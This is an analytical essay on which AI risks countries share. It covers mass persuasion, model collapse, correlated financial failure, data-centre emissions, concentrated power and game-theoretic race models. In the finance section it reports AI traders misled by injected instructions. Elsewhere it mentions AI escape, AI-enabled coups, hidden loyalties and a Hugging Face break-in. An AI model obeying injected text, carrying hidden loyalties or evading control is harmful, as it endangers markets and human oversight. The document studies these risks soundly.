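| Case | Who is exposed? | Can a country protect itself alone? | Where can it start? | Whose effort lowers the risk? | Would activity move abroad? | Shared? |
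|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass persuasion | The people it targets | Largely | Anywhere online | The target country and large platforms | Yes | Slightly |
| Machine-written text on the web | AI developers and readers, especially in small languages | Partly | Any website | Everyone who publishes, and whoever keeps clean archives | Yes | Partly |
| Financial firms failing together | Countries with linked markets | Partly | Large financial centers and AI suppliers | Mainly those centers' regulators | Yes | Partly |
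| Data centers' greenhouse emissions | Every country | No | Any grid that burns fossil fuels | Everyone's total effort | Yes | Yes |
| Data centers' water use and grid strain | People nearby | Yes | At the data center | The host government | Yes, and the strain moves too | No |
| Power in a few people's hands | Everyone outside the group | Rarely | Countries with frontier AI | Those countries | Yes | No, because some people gain |
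| Gradual loss of human influence to AI | Everyone | Partly | Any society that hands over its decisions | Everyone, especially leading countries | Yes | Yes, if it happens |

### Mass persuasion

A persuasion campaign can easily cross borders because it needs only an internet connection and an audience. AI makes it cheap to hold a separate conversation with each member of the audience. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had almost 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with AI models. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51 percent more persuasive, but the methods that increased persuasiveness also tended to reduce accuracy. The participants had agreed to these conversations, whereas a propagandist would first have to get people to talk to the model.

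An influence campaign mainly harms the country whose people it targets. In December 2024, Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election after intelligence reports of a coordinated TikTok campaign for the candidate who came first. Romanians had to vote again five months later, while elections in Portugal were not affected. A manipulated election can affect other countries if the new government leaves an alliance or starts a war, but some of those countries may welcome the change. The government behind a campaign usually expects to gain from it, so persuasion by states looks more like a contest than a commons problem.

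Countries can do a lot to protect themselves. South Korea bans campaigning with AI-made fake videos in the 90 days before an election. The European Union can fine the largest platforms up to 6 percent of their worldwide sales if they neglect risks to elections. But a foreign operator may be beyond the reach of these rules, and a private conversation with an AI model leaves no public post for journalists to check. A government strong enough to block all foreign persuasion could also block criticism of itself. Still, media literacy lessons in Finland help Finns even if other countries teach none, so there is little free riding.

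A bias in a widely used AI model is a better candidate for a shared risk, because the same model may advise people in a hundred countries. Still, fixing it takes few participants. If one large market required the developer to test for the bias, the developer might find it easier to correct the model for everyone than to maintain two versions. Mass persuasion is therefore a risk that many countries face but share only slightly.

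### Machine-written text on the web

A persuasion campaign targets particular people, but machine-written text can affect anyone who uses the web, including the companies that train AI models on it. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimated the amount of such text from a sample of more than 5 million pages collected between 2019 and 2026. In August 2026, about 24 percent of pages contained text AI had written or edited, compared with almost none before 2022. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

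Programs that detect AI text sometimes flag human writing and sometimes miss AI writing. Visokay and colleagues corrected for these errors by testing their two detectors on texts of known origin and on pages from before 2022, when nearly every flagged page must have been a false alarm.

Most of the growth came from sites that few others link to, such as those of small businesses and local clubs. AI text appeared on 27.5 percent of pages in the least-linked group and 11.6 percent in the most-linked group, which includes WordPress.org and the Internet Archive. Government and university sites had less AI text than commercial ones. The 24 percent figure is a share of pages, not visits, so AI text makes up a smaller share of what people read if they spend more time on well-linked sites. The figure also includes pages that a person wrote and then asked AI to polish, which may not have lowered their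 quality.

### Model collapse

Developers worry about model collapse, in which models trained on other models' output get worse. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, a 2024 study in *Nature* by Shumailov and colleagues, drew wide attention to the problem. The researchers trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it generate new text, trained the next model on that text, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors. When they kept a tenth of the original text in the training data, the models got only slightly worse.

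When models learn from the output of earlier models, rare content disappears first. Suppose one document in a collection of 1,000 uses a certain dialect word, and each new model learns from 1,000 documents written by the previous model. Even a model that uses the word at the original rate has a 37% chance of writing 1,000 documents without it, and later models then have no way to learn it. The chance that the word has vanished after five generations is about 73%. If developers kept the original documents in the training data, every model would still be trained on the word.

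Gerstgrasser and colleagues calculated the difference for a simple statistical model in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024). If each generation's output replaces the earlier data, the error after ten generations is ten times the error after one. If the data accumulates, the nth generation adds 1/n² as much error as the first, because its output is a small part of the total. These additions (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) never total more than about 1.64 times the first generation's error, however many generations follow.

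Later research agrees that access to real data matters most. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), collapse is inevitable for models trained only on synthetic data, and accumulating real data reduces it. The review also warns that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse, which seems to conflict with the more reassuring results. This is partly because researchers define collapse differently. Of the definitions listed in *Context Collapse* (2026), the strictest counts any increase in error as collapse, while another requires the error to grow without limit. A model trained on a web that is one-quarter AI text could easily meet the strictest definition without coming near the other.

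One developer's practices can also harm another's models. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) studies networks of models that learn from one another's output. A model that trains only on its own output collapses, and so does any model that learns from it, even one that also uses real data. But a model can train entirely on another's output without collapsing if that other model learns from real data. The proofs cover much simpler models than those behind chatbots, and a real developer could notice a bad source and drop it.

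Human-written text on the open web is therefore close to a common-pool resource. Access to it is hard to restrict, and although reading a page doesn't use it up, adding machine-written pages lowers the quality of the mix for everyone. Someone who fills a website with generated articles keeps the advertising income and leaves others almost all the work of separating those articles from human writing, much as Hardin's factory owner leaves others to deal with his waste.

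The resemblance is imperfect because developers can protect themselves. They can keep archives from before 2022, buy access to books and newspapers, filter out low-quality pages, and check synthetic answers to mathematics or programming problems before training on them. Models kept improving through 2026 while AI text spread across the web, so these defenses seem to be working. But they cost money, and old archives contain nothing about recent events.

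*The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (2026) argues that model collapse may harm speakers of small languages most, because generated text can more easily overwhelm the small amount of human writing in those languages, and collecting more is expensive. Visokay and colleagues found that English pages currently contain a higher share of AI text than pages in other languages, but English also has far more human writing.

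National rules can help in some cases. China has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025. These labels help developers in any country who collect the pages, but they don't cover pages from other countries. Iceland could protect Icelandic fairly well by itself, since few outsiders use the language and its national library could archive human writing in it. No single country could do the same for new writing in English, which comes from all over the world. The risk is partly shared, and the harm is modest on present evidence.

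### Many banks, few models

If many financial firms rely on the same AI model, one mistake can hit all of them at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten banks use ten different models to decide who gets a loan, and that each model has a 2% chance of a serious error in a given year. If the errors are independent, the chance that five or more banks make one in the same year is less than one in a million. Now suppose a better model appears, with a 1% chance of error, and each bank halves its own risk by switching to it. Once all ten have switched, there is a 1% chance each year that all ten will make the same error.

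An economy can usually cope with one bank in trouble, but ten at once could cause a recession. A bank has little reason to consider that risk when it chooses an AI model, so the risk is an externality.

Using different models may help less than one would expect. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios. They separated each model's trades into a part that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value, and a remainder. If the remainders have variance σ² (a measure of how widely they scatter) and an average correlation of ρ, the average remainder of N models has a variance of

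(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Adding models shrinks the first term toward zero but leaves the second, ρσ², as a floor. Ross and colleagues measured a variance of 0.021 for a single model and a floor of 0.010. The table applies the formula to these figures.

| Number of models | Variance if the models were independent | Variance with the measured correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| 2 | 0.011 | 0.016 |
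| 8 | 0.003 | 0.011 |
| Very many | Nearly 0 | 0.010 |

More capable models had more similar remainders, and it made no significant difference whether the same company had built them. If that holds generally, a bank that buys from a second supplier gets less protection than it might expect. But the result comes from only seven models, and the 21 pairs among them overlap.

Ross and colleagues then had AI models trade a single asset in a simulated market. With accurate information, the price followed the asset's true value more closely as AI traders replaced traders who bought and sold at random. In another version, the AI traders saw eight comments every round, all claiming that the stated value was 25 to 30 percent too high and telling them to use a lower figure. When AI made all the trades, the average pricing error reached five to seven times the baseline. The experiment shows how a crash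 could happen but gives little evidence of how likely one is, because the comments included instructions, nobody contradicted them, and the market had no skeptical people ready to buy at the low price.

An experiment by Federal Reserve economists is more reassuring. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated with AI models a study in which 32 finance professionals chose between relying on their own information and following the market. The professionals relied on their own information 46 to 51 percent of the time, and the AI models did so 61 to 97 percent of the time. AI traders might therefore copy one another less than human traders do, and so inflate fewer bubbles. But Hansen and Lee deliberately left out the risk that firms adopt similar models. Two AI traders can sell at the same time without copying each other if they read the same news and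 reason about it in the same way.

The type of AI matters too. In *Ex Machina*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues compared simulated investors deciding whether to withdraw money from a fund. Those that had learned by trial and error coordinated well but withdrew too much when there was a risk of default.

### What financial authorities have found

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, has named four weaknesses that AI could make worse: dependence on a few outside suppliers, markets that move together, cyberattacks, and poor models, data or oversight within firms. The FSB's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) includes a survey that drew 28 responses from authorities. Most collected data on how firms use AI, but only a few collected any on whether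 AI was making markets move together, so the lack of evidence for this effect is not very reassuring.

Dependence on suppliers is easier to see. In July 2024, a faulty update from CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers and disrupted airlines, banks and hospitals in many countries within hours. AI did not cause the crashes, but a failure at a major AI supplier could spread in the same way. Tobias Adrian of the International Monetary Fund considers concentration among suppliers the main systemic risk to financial infrastructure. In *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change* (2026), he also warns that future flash crashes may come from many AI systems reacting at once to the same information.

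Institutions can share a risk even when they use the same technology for different tasks, according to European Central Bank research from November 2026 reported in EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). A bank that uses a model to detect fraud and a fund that uses the same model to choose shares would both be disrupted if it went down.

In August, FSB chair Andrew Bailey told G20 finance ministers that the most immediate concern about frontier AI was its effect on cyberattacks (FSB, 2026). Here too, firms don't bear all the harm their carelessness causes. Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* that private incentives to manage cyber risk are limited, and they call for stronger international coordination.

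Stock markets could also fall because investors have paid too much for AI companies. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that current prices depend on very ambitious earnings expectations. Such a fall would spread across borders, but it would be an ordinary investment bust that could happen even if no bank used AI.

Each country can do a good deal to protect its own financial system. Its regulators can pause trading when prices plunge, make banks hold more capital, and require a backup for any critical supplier. Regulators can also make the problem worse. Adrian points out that if they implicitly favor a few approved AI suppliers, more firms will depend on the same ones. No country can fully shield itself from a crash that starts in New York or London. In the 2008 crisis, losses on American mortgages helped bring down banks in Europe.

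Correlated financial failure is therefore a risk shared by countries with linked markets, and regulators of the largest financial centers bear the greatest responsibility for it. Strict rules in one center could push trading to another, but regulators have long experience with that problem and established bodies to deal with it. Coordination on AI is still loose. In June 2026, the FSB proposed sound practices for firms that adopt AI, but Linklaters' *FSB seeks input on sound practices for responsible AI adoption* notes that they are not meant to set an international standard.

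### Electricity, emissions and water

Data centers used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* from the International Energy Agency (IEA). In November 2026, the IEA raised its projection for 2030 from 950 TWh to 1,000 TWh. AI facilities account for about three-quarters of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). The table compares these figures with the IEA's estimates of world electricity use, from Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*.

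| Year | Data centers | World | Data centers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 485 TWh | 28,200 TWh | 1.7% |
| 2030 (projected) | 1,000 TWh | 33,600 TWh | 3.0% |

On these figures, data centers would cause about a tenth of the growth in world electricity use over the five years. Air conditioning, electric vehicles, industry and other uses would cause the rest. But data centers' demand rose by 17 percent in 2025, compared with 3 percent for all electricity, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. The projection could be too high or too low, because it depends on whether investors keep paying for new construction.

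The effect on the climate depends on how utilities generate the power. Coal plants emit roughly a kilogram of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, gas plants less than half of that, and nuclear plants and wind farms none while running. If the average were 400 grams, 1,000 TWh would add 400 million tons a year, or about 1 percent of the world's present emissions from energy. The average should fall as cleaner sources grow. The IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030* forecasts that renewables and nuclear power will supply half of the world's electricity by 2030. But a new data center may run on gas if gas plants are the quickest to build.

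Data center emissions add to climate change, which is a global commons problem. Many data centers can serve customers on another continent, so a strict national rule could lead companies to build them abroad, where the emissions would continue. But little about this problem is specific to AI. A ton of carbon dioxide from a data center does the same damage as a ton from a cement plant, so a carbon tax or a limit on total emissions would cover both. Countries already negotiate over emissions under the UN climate convention, and a separate AI treaty would add little.

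Water use and grid strain are local problems. A data center that takes cooling water from a river leaves less for nearby farms and towns, but it causes no shortage in a country with separate rivers. In Ireland, data centers used about 22 percent of metered electricity in 2024, and the authorities restricted new connections around Dublin. Britain faces a similar decision over 140 proposed data center schemes, which could need 50 gigawatts, 5 gigawatts more than the country's current peak demand, according to the IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*. Developers may never build many of them, and the government can refuse permission for others.

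If a country's rules block a data center and it is built abroad instead, the strain on water and power moves with it, so the rules still protect the people they were written for. The main exceptions are rivers and grids that cross borders, but the few neighboring countries that share them can negotiate among themselves. Governments that treat all of AI's environmental effects as one global problem may wait for a treaty on problems that a planning office could handle.

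### Concentrated power and human agency

Concentrated power differs from pollution because someone holds it and usually wants to keep it. Preventing it is a common interest only if nearly everyone would be worse off under it.

Blomquist and colleagues describe human agency, meaning people's ability to make meaningful choices and keep control of their lives, as a universal good. They suggest that its loss would affect everyone, whatever their circumstances, but do not explain in detail how it would happen.

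*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers, and that this need would weaken if AI systems did most of the work. A government that got most of its revenue from AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens, much as some governments with large oil revenues can ignore theirs. This could happen without anyone planning it, because companies and countries that kept people in charge might fall behind those that did not.

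On this account, even the apparent winners eventually lose, because they too come to depend on systems they no longer direct. Countries would then have the same reason to cooperate as in other commons problems. The argument is plausible but untested. It assumes that people who have the vote and the support of the police and courts would not stop the process partway, although many democracies have taxed and regulated powerful industries.

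People could also lose their influence to other people. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a small group seize a country without the help of soldiers and officials, who might refuse. The citizens of the leading AI country would be among the first victims, so a country's lead in AI could be bad for most of its people. This suggests that ordinary people everywhere share an interest in preventing such coups, though their rulers may not.

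The opposing case is based on power being relative. A company that dominates the AI market benefits its shareholders while its customers pay more, and the government of a dominant country can set terms for other countries. Blomquist and colleagues themselves warn that restrictions on AI exports could divide the world into AI "haves" and "have-nots", and the haves would have little reason to object. Anthropic's argument for a commanding American lead is also hard to reconcile with a shared interest in preventing any country from dominating.

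Whether rivals could still agree depends partly on how likely each thinks it is to win. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the state that wins control of the most powerful AI gains 10 and the loser loses 30. A state that expects to win with probability p can expect 10p − 30(1 − p) from the contest, and 0 from an agreement that prevents anyone from dominating. It prefers the contest only if p is above 75%. Two rivals that see their chances as equal would both sign. If each believes it has an 80% chance, neither will sign, although they can't both be right.

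The common interest in this example lasts only until one side is clearly ahead. Countries with no chance of winning would favor an agreement throughout, but they have the least influence over it and few defenses of their own. The European Union can use competition law against foreign companies because they want access to its large market, but a small country that tried the same might lose the service. A dominant company's home government is usually best placed to restrain it, but may regard the company as a national asset.

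Concentrated power in human hands is therefore a contest that most of the world has an interest in nobody winning. A gradual loss of influence to AI systems would be a shared risk, for much the same reason as a sudden loss of control. Some safeguards would help with both concentrated power and gradual loss of influence, without requiring rivals to give up their ambitions. For example, governments could have independent experts check that the AI systems used by their armies and ministries obey the law and contain no hidden loyalty to one person. A president who is not the object of such a loyalty has as much reason as any citizen to want that check.

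## Studying the incentives with models and experiments

Public documents show which AI risks governments acknowledge, but not what a government or company would do once restraint put it at a serious disadvantage. Nobody can rerun the AI race under different rules, so researchers write mathematical models, have volunteers play games for money, give similar games to AI models, and ask experts to play the parts of governments and companies.

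### A race between development teams

A formal model shows what players would do under certain assumptions. It can reveal a mistake in an argument or an effect nobody expected, but it can't show that the assumptions are true.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modeled n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so a team can gain speed by taking fewer precautions. The team with the highest score finishes first, and its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

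A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 0, teams don't care who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same safety level s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing is worth se, so the team gains εse/μ. But the cut also makes disaster more likely in the races it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, at s = μ/(en), or at full safety if that figure exceeds 1. More teams and more enmity therefore mean less safety. A larger μ means more safety, because skill then matters more relative to recklessness.

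The calculation changes when everyone's capabilities are public. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety level s. To draw level, the second team would have to cut its own safety to s − Δ. It would get s − Δ by winning that way and s(1 − e) by letting the leader win, so overtaking isn't worthwhile if s is at most Δ/e. The leader therefore sets s = Δ/e, which means it takes almost no precautions when its lead is very small.

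The table applies the formulas to races in which μ is 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Disaster risk if no team knows any capability | If each team knows only its own | If all teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowledge can also raise the risk, which is less obvious than the danger from rivalry and crowding. The risk is lowest in every row when teams don't know any team's capabilities, because a team that can't tell how close the race is has less reason to take risks. Private knowledge is sometimes riskier than public knowledge. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 1, the risk is 56% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if all capabilities are public.

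Extra teams can also make the race safer. If teams know only their own capabilities, the weak ones take the most risk, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. When μ is 5 and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3.0% to 1.3%.

### Cooperation that spreads by imitation

*The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2021) examines when AI researchers would follow voluntary ethics guidelines, of which an earlier survey had found 84. It assumes that people copy whoever seems to be doing well, unlike the teams in the previous model, which calculate perfectly.

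In the simulations, a population of 100 splits into groups of up to 20, such as research laboratories. Everyone starts with an endowment of 1. Cooperators follow the guidelines at a cost c, and defectors ignore them and pay nothing. If the number of cooperators in a group reaches a threshold, everyone in the group keeps the rest of their endowment. Otherwise, each member loses a fraction m of the endowment with probability r, an expected loss of rm.

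A defector always ends up with c more than a cooperator in the same group. A person gains by cooperating only when their decision carries the group over the threshold. Suppose c is 0.1, rm is 0.5, half of each group has to cooperate, and half of the population currently does. In a group of four, one person's decision makes the difference 37.5% of the time, so the expected benefit of cooperating is 0.19, which is more than c. In a group of 20, it makes the difference only about 18% of the time, so the expected benefit falls to 0.09 and defecting is the better choice.

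In these simulations, strategies spread when one person compares payoffs with another and copies the other's strategy. Someone who earns 0.1 less than the other person switches 62% of the time. People sometimes copy a worse strategy, and a few change strategies at random.

LaCroix and Mohseni found four patterns. In one, nearly everyone defects. In two others, universal defection and a mixture of cooperators and defectors are both stable, and the population spends most of its time near one or the other. In the fourth, which is rare, nearly everyone cooperates. Cooperation does better when it requires little sacrifice, when groups are small, and when people think failure would be likely and harmful. A low threshold usually helps as well.

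They conclude that agreements should start with small, voluntary groups and a few modest demands, because each added demand gives people another reason to stay out. The advice about small groups is sound for guidelines whose benefits stay within a laboratory, but it doesn't carry over well to a global commons problem, because in the model a group that fails harms only itself. If an AI system escaped from one laboratory, the others would suffer too, however well they had kept their own agreements.

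### Newer models of racing and restraint

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that a disaster could be no worse than losing to a rival at maximum enmity. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) drops that limit. In its model, two states each choose whether to pause work on superintelligence or race, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Winning safely has a value of 1, and the harm from losing control can be many times as large.

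When that cost is low and the two states are nearly level, both race. When it is high enough, each pauses whatever the other does. Other settings produce an assurance game, or lead the stronger state to pause while the weaker one races to catch up. A smaller prize for winning and doubt about whether superintelligence is possible both make a joint pause easier to sustain.

Roussel and colleagues argue that a pause is becoming more plausible because people increasingly see loss of control as harmful. They cite open letters and opinion polls, among other evidence. These show public and expert concern, but they are much weaker evidence of how a government would weigh a catastrophe against losing to its rival. The 15% risk is also an assumption, which they base loosely on surveys of AI researchers.

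Rivals can watch each other and react in other recent models. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can change how fast they develop their technology at any moment, while safety research advances at a fixed rate g, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed. If the leading firm's technology gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β.

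The outcome depends on a single summary of the danger, the effective hazard, which is roughly the rate at which disaster would strike if both firms raced:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), both race. This is the extra profit growth they get from racing together instead of keeping pace with safety research.
- Above (1 − g)α, endless racing is no longer an equilibrium. This is the extra growth one firm gets from racing when its rival races anyway.
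- Between these two levels, the firms can settle into racing or restraint, and both would do better with restraint.

When α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, the two limits are 0.5 and 1. Faster safety research makes the technology safer. It also lowers both limits, which favors restraint.

Secrecy makes restraint harder because a firm can build a large lead if it can work on an internal model for a long time before its rival finds out. In the middle range, restraint survives only if the rival finds out soon enough. This is directly relevant to AI, since the system that broke into Hugging Face included a model that OpenAI had not released.

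A companion model, in Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), adds distrust. A firm that stops cannot restart, and each firm suspects that its rival may be the kind that never stops. With little trust, both race until disaster strikes. With moderate trust, stopping immediately and racing until disaster are both possible equilibria. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. Faster detection of a rival's stop can at first do harm, because it tempts each firm to wait for the other to stop first, but fast enough detection supports stopping.

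| Model | What rivals can see | Effect of seeing more, or sooner |
|---|---|---|
| *Racing to the Precipice* | One another's capability, before a single choice | Usually more danger |
| *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | One another's progress, after a delay | Restraint is easier to sustain |
| *Racing to Ruin* | Whether the other has stopped, after a delay | Can weaken restraint at first, then supports it |

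These results differ mainly because the teams in the oldest model choose once and can't respond to what the others do. Real developers make new decisions every month, so the later models fit them better. The older result could still apply to a final sprint in which nobody had time to react.

### When the conclusion is among the assumptions

The usual error with formal models is to choose payoffs that assume the conclusion and then present it as a finding. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the arms race as a prisoner's dilemma in which states value relative capability over absolute safety. With these payoffs, every state will cut precautions to the minimum if they slow it down. The derivation may be correct, but people mostly disagree about whether states have those priorities, which the model assumes.

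Other simplifications can matter as much. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) acknowledges that its race has only two identical players and that safety knowledge grows at a fixed rate. A government can't use such a model to decide whether to spend more on safety research. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, firms care only about their own profits, so the models can show when self-interest is enough to produce restraint, but they leave out the harm to everyone else.

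A better practice is to work out the result for a wide range of payoffs, as Roussel and colleagues do, and then look for evidence about which payoffs are realistic. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, suggest what to measure. They expect companies to cooperate more readily when they trust each other, gain a lot from mutual cooperation, lose little if a rival cheats, gain little from cheating themselves, and would all suffer if everyone cheated. They also point out that a company that comes later can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, so being first is not always an advantage. If that is true of AI, many race models overstate the incentive to race.

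### Groups that lose their money together

In laboratory experiments, the researcher still sets the payoffs, but real people replace the model's assumed players and decide how to respond. Randomly assigning participants to different rules shows whether the rules affect their choices.

*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski et al., 2008) introduced the standard experiment on shared catastrophes. Students played in groups of six, and each started with €40. In each of ten rounds, every player paid €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the group had collected €120 by the end, the players kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they lost that money with a probability they knew from the start. A player who paid a fair share of €2 a round in a successful group kept €20.

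| Chance of losing everything if the group fell short | Average amount kept by a player who paid nothing and whose group fell short | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | 0 of 10 |

At a 10% risk, players were better off falling short, since paying nothing left them with €36 on average and reaching the target left them with €20. The result at 90% is more worrying because half of the groups missed the target, even though everyone knew where it was and would have been far better off reaching it. With only ten groups, though, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 80%.

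This supports the view that people restrain themselves more when they think the danger is greater. It also suggests that even a very likely catastrophe doesn't guarantee cooperation.

### When nobody knows where the danger starts

The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg studied how uncertainty about a threshold affects cooperation. In their first study, *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), fear of missing a known threshold made players very likely to cooperate, even when they were unsure how bad missing it would be. Cooperation collapsed when players were unsure where the threshold lay.

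Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then looked for the amount of uncertainty at which this happens. They put 500 students into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and ten at €1, and every chip returned €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, each member lost €15. The number required was 150 on average, but some groups knew only the range it would be drawn from.

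A player who buys one more expensive chip pays €1 and gets €0.05 back, a net cost of €0.95. If the required number could be anywhere in a range w chips wide, that chip lowers the risk of disaster by 1/w, which is worth €15/w to the player. In theory, then, buying it makes sense only if w is less than about 15.8.

| Chips required | Value to the buyer of one more chip | Groups that avoided disaster | Players who bought at least as many chips as they had pledged |
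|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | Up to €15 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 for certain; the rest had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | None, though one group slightly reduced its risk | 18% |

When the range was widened by only ten chips, from 145–155 to 140–160, players no longer succeeded at all. With the narrower range, they pledged what they intended to give, but with the wider one they mostly used their pledges to get others to contribute.

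In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) tested whether a warning partway through a game could rescue cooperation, using 240 people in groups of six. Some groups knew at first only that the target lay between $0 and $240, then learned a narrower range halfway through the ten rounds. Narrowing the range to $108–$132 increased cooperation but did not reliably prevent disaster, while narrowing it to $84–$156 did not help.

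In all of these games, players knew the odds of each possible target. Experiments in which players don't know the odds have had mixed results, according to the review in *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns*. In some, groups did worse than when they knew the odds, and in others there was no significant difference.

### How far these results apply to AI

Nobody knows how capable an AI system would have to be to escape human control permanently, and experts disagree about how likely that is. In this respect, AI looks more like the games in which players failed than those in which they succeeded. Incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in are warnings of a sort, but they didn't narrow down where the point of no return lies.

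The experiments also cast doubt on the assumption in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that firms always know exactly how far safety research has come. Firms could find restraint harder to sustain if they had to guess.

One response is to agree on an artificial threshold. The perplexity limit that OpenAI proposed would give developers a definite number to aim at. But crossing it would not itself cause a disaster, so governments or companies would have to impose a penalty for crossing it. Barrett and Dannenberg reach the same conclusion about the climate and point to the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol as a model.

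Whether uncertainty destroys cooperation depends on the stakes. If each student had stood to lose €150 instead of €15, the dividing line would have been at about 158 chips, and even the range from 100 to 200 would have fallen on the side favorable to cooperation. A catastrophe that killed much of a country's population would be an enormous loss compared with the cost of most safety measures, and experimenters can't put anything like that at stake.

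In other ways the games make cooperation look easier than it is. The players are equally powerful, the computer reports every contribution accurately, and nobody wins a prize for finishing ahead of the others. The contributions also add up, so generous players can make up for selfish ones. Preventing an AI system's escape is closer to a weakest-link problem, in which the outcome depends on whoever contributes least.

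The direction of an effect found in an experiment, such as the damage done by an uncertain threshold, is more likely to carry over to other settings than its size. The usual error is to read success rates as forecasts. Half of the groups succeeded at a 90% risk, but governments facing such a risk wouldn't necessarily have an even chance of success.

### An experiment with a race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) included the missing prize in their experiment, reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They paired people online as rival technology companies. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved the company forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The leader won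 a prize, but a winner who had played unsafely might lose everything. That risk grew with the share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

The researchers had registered two predictions in advance, and both failed. People took about as many unsafe steps when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices.

In an exploratory analysis of 338 players, the rival's behavior mattered more. When a player had just chosen safely and the race was level, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played unsafely. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but this result was weaker and depended on how the researchers set up the analysis. Despite the paper's title, Fernández Domingos and Han caution that these are associations and don't prove that falling behind causes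 recklessness.

The finding fits the idea that unsafe behavior spreads from one competitor to another. But the risk in this game fell only on the player who took it, so the experiment is about competition rather than a shared catastrophe. A version in which one player's unsafe choices could ruin both would be closer to the AI problem.

### AI agents as players

AI models can play thousands of games at little cost, and researchers can change one instruction at a time. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti et al., 2024) uses these models to recreate Hardin's pasture, a fishery and a pollution problem. In the fishery, five copies of a language model share a lake holding 100 tons of fish. Each month they decide how much to catch and discuss it, and then the remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If the stock drops below 5 tons, the fishery collapses.

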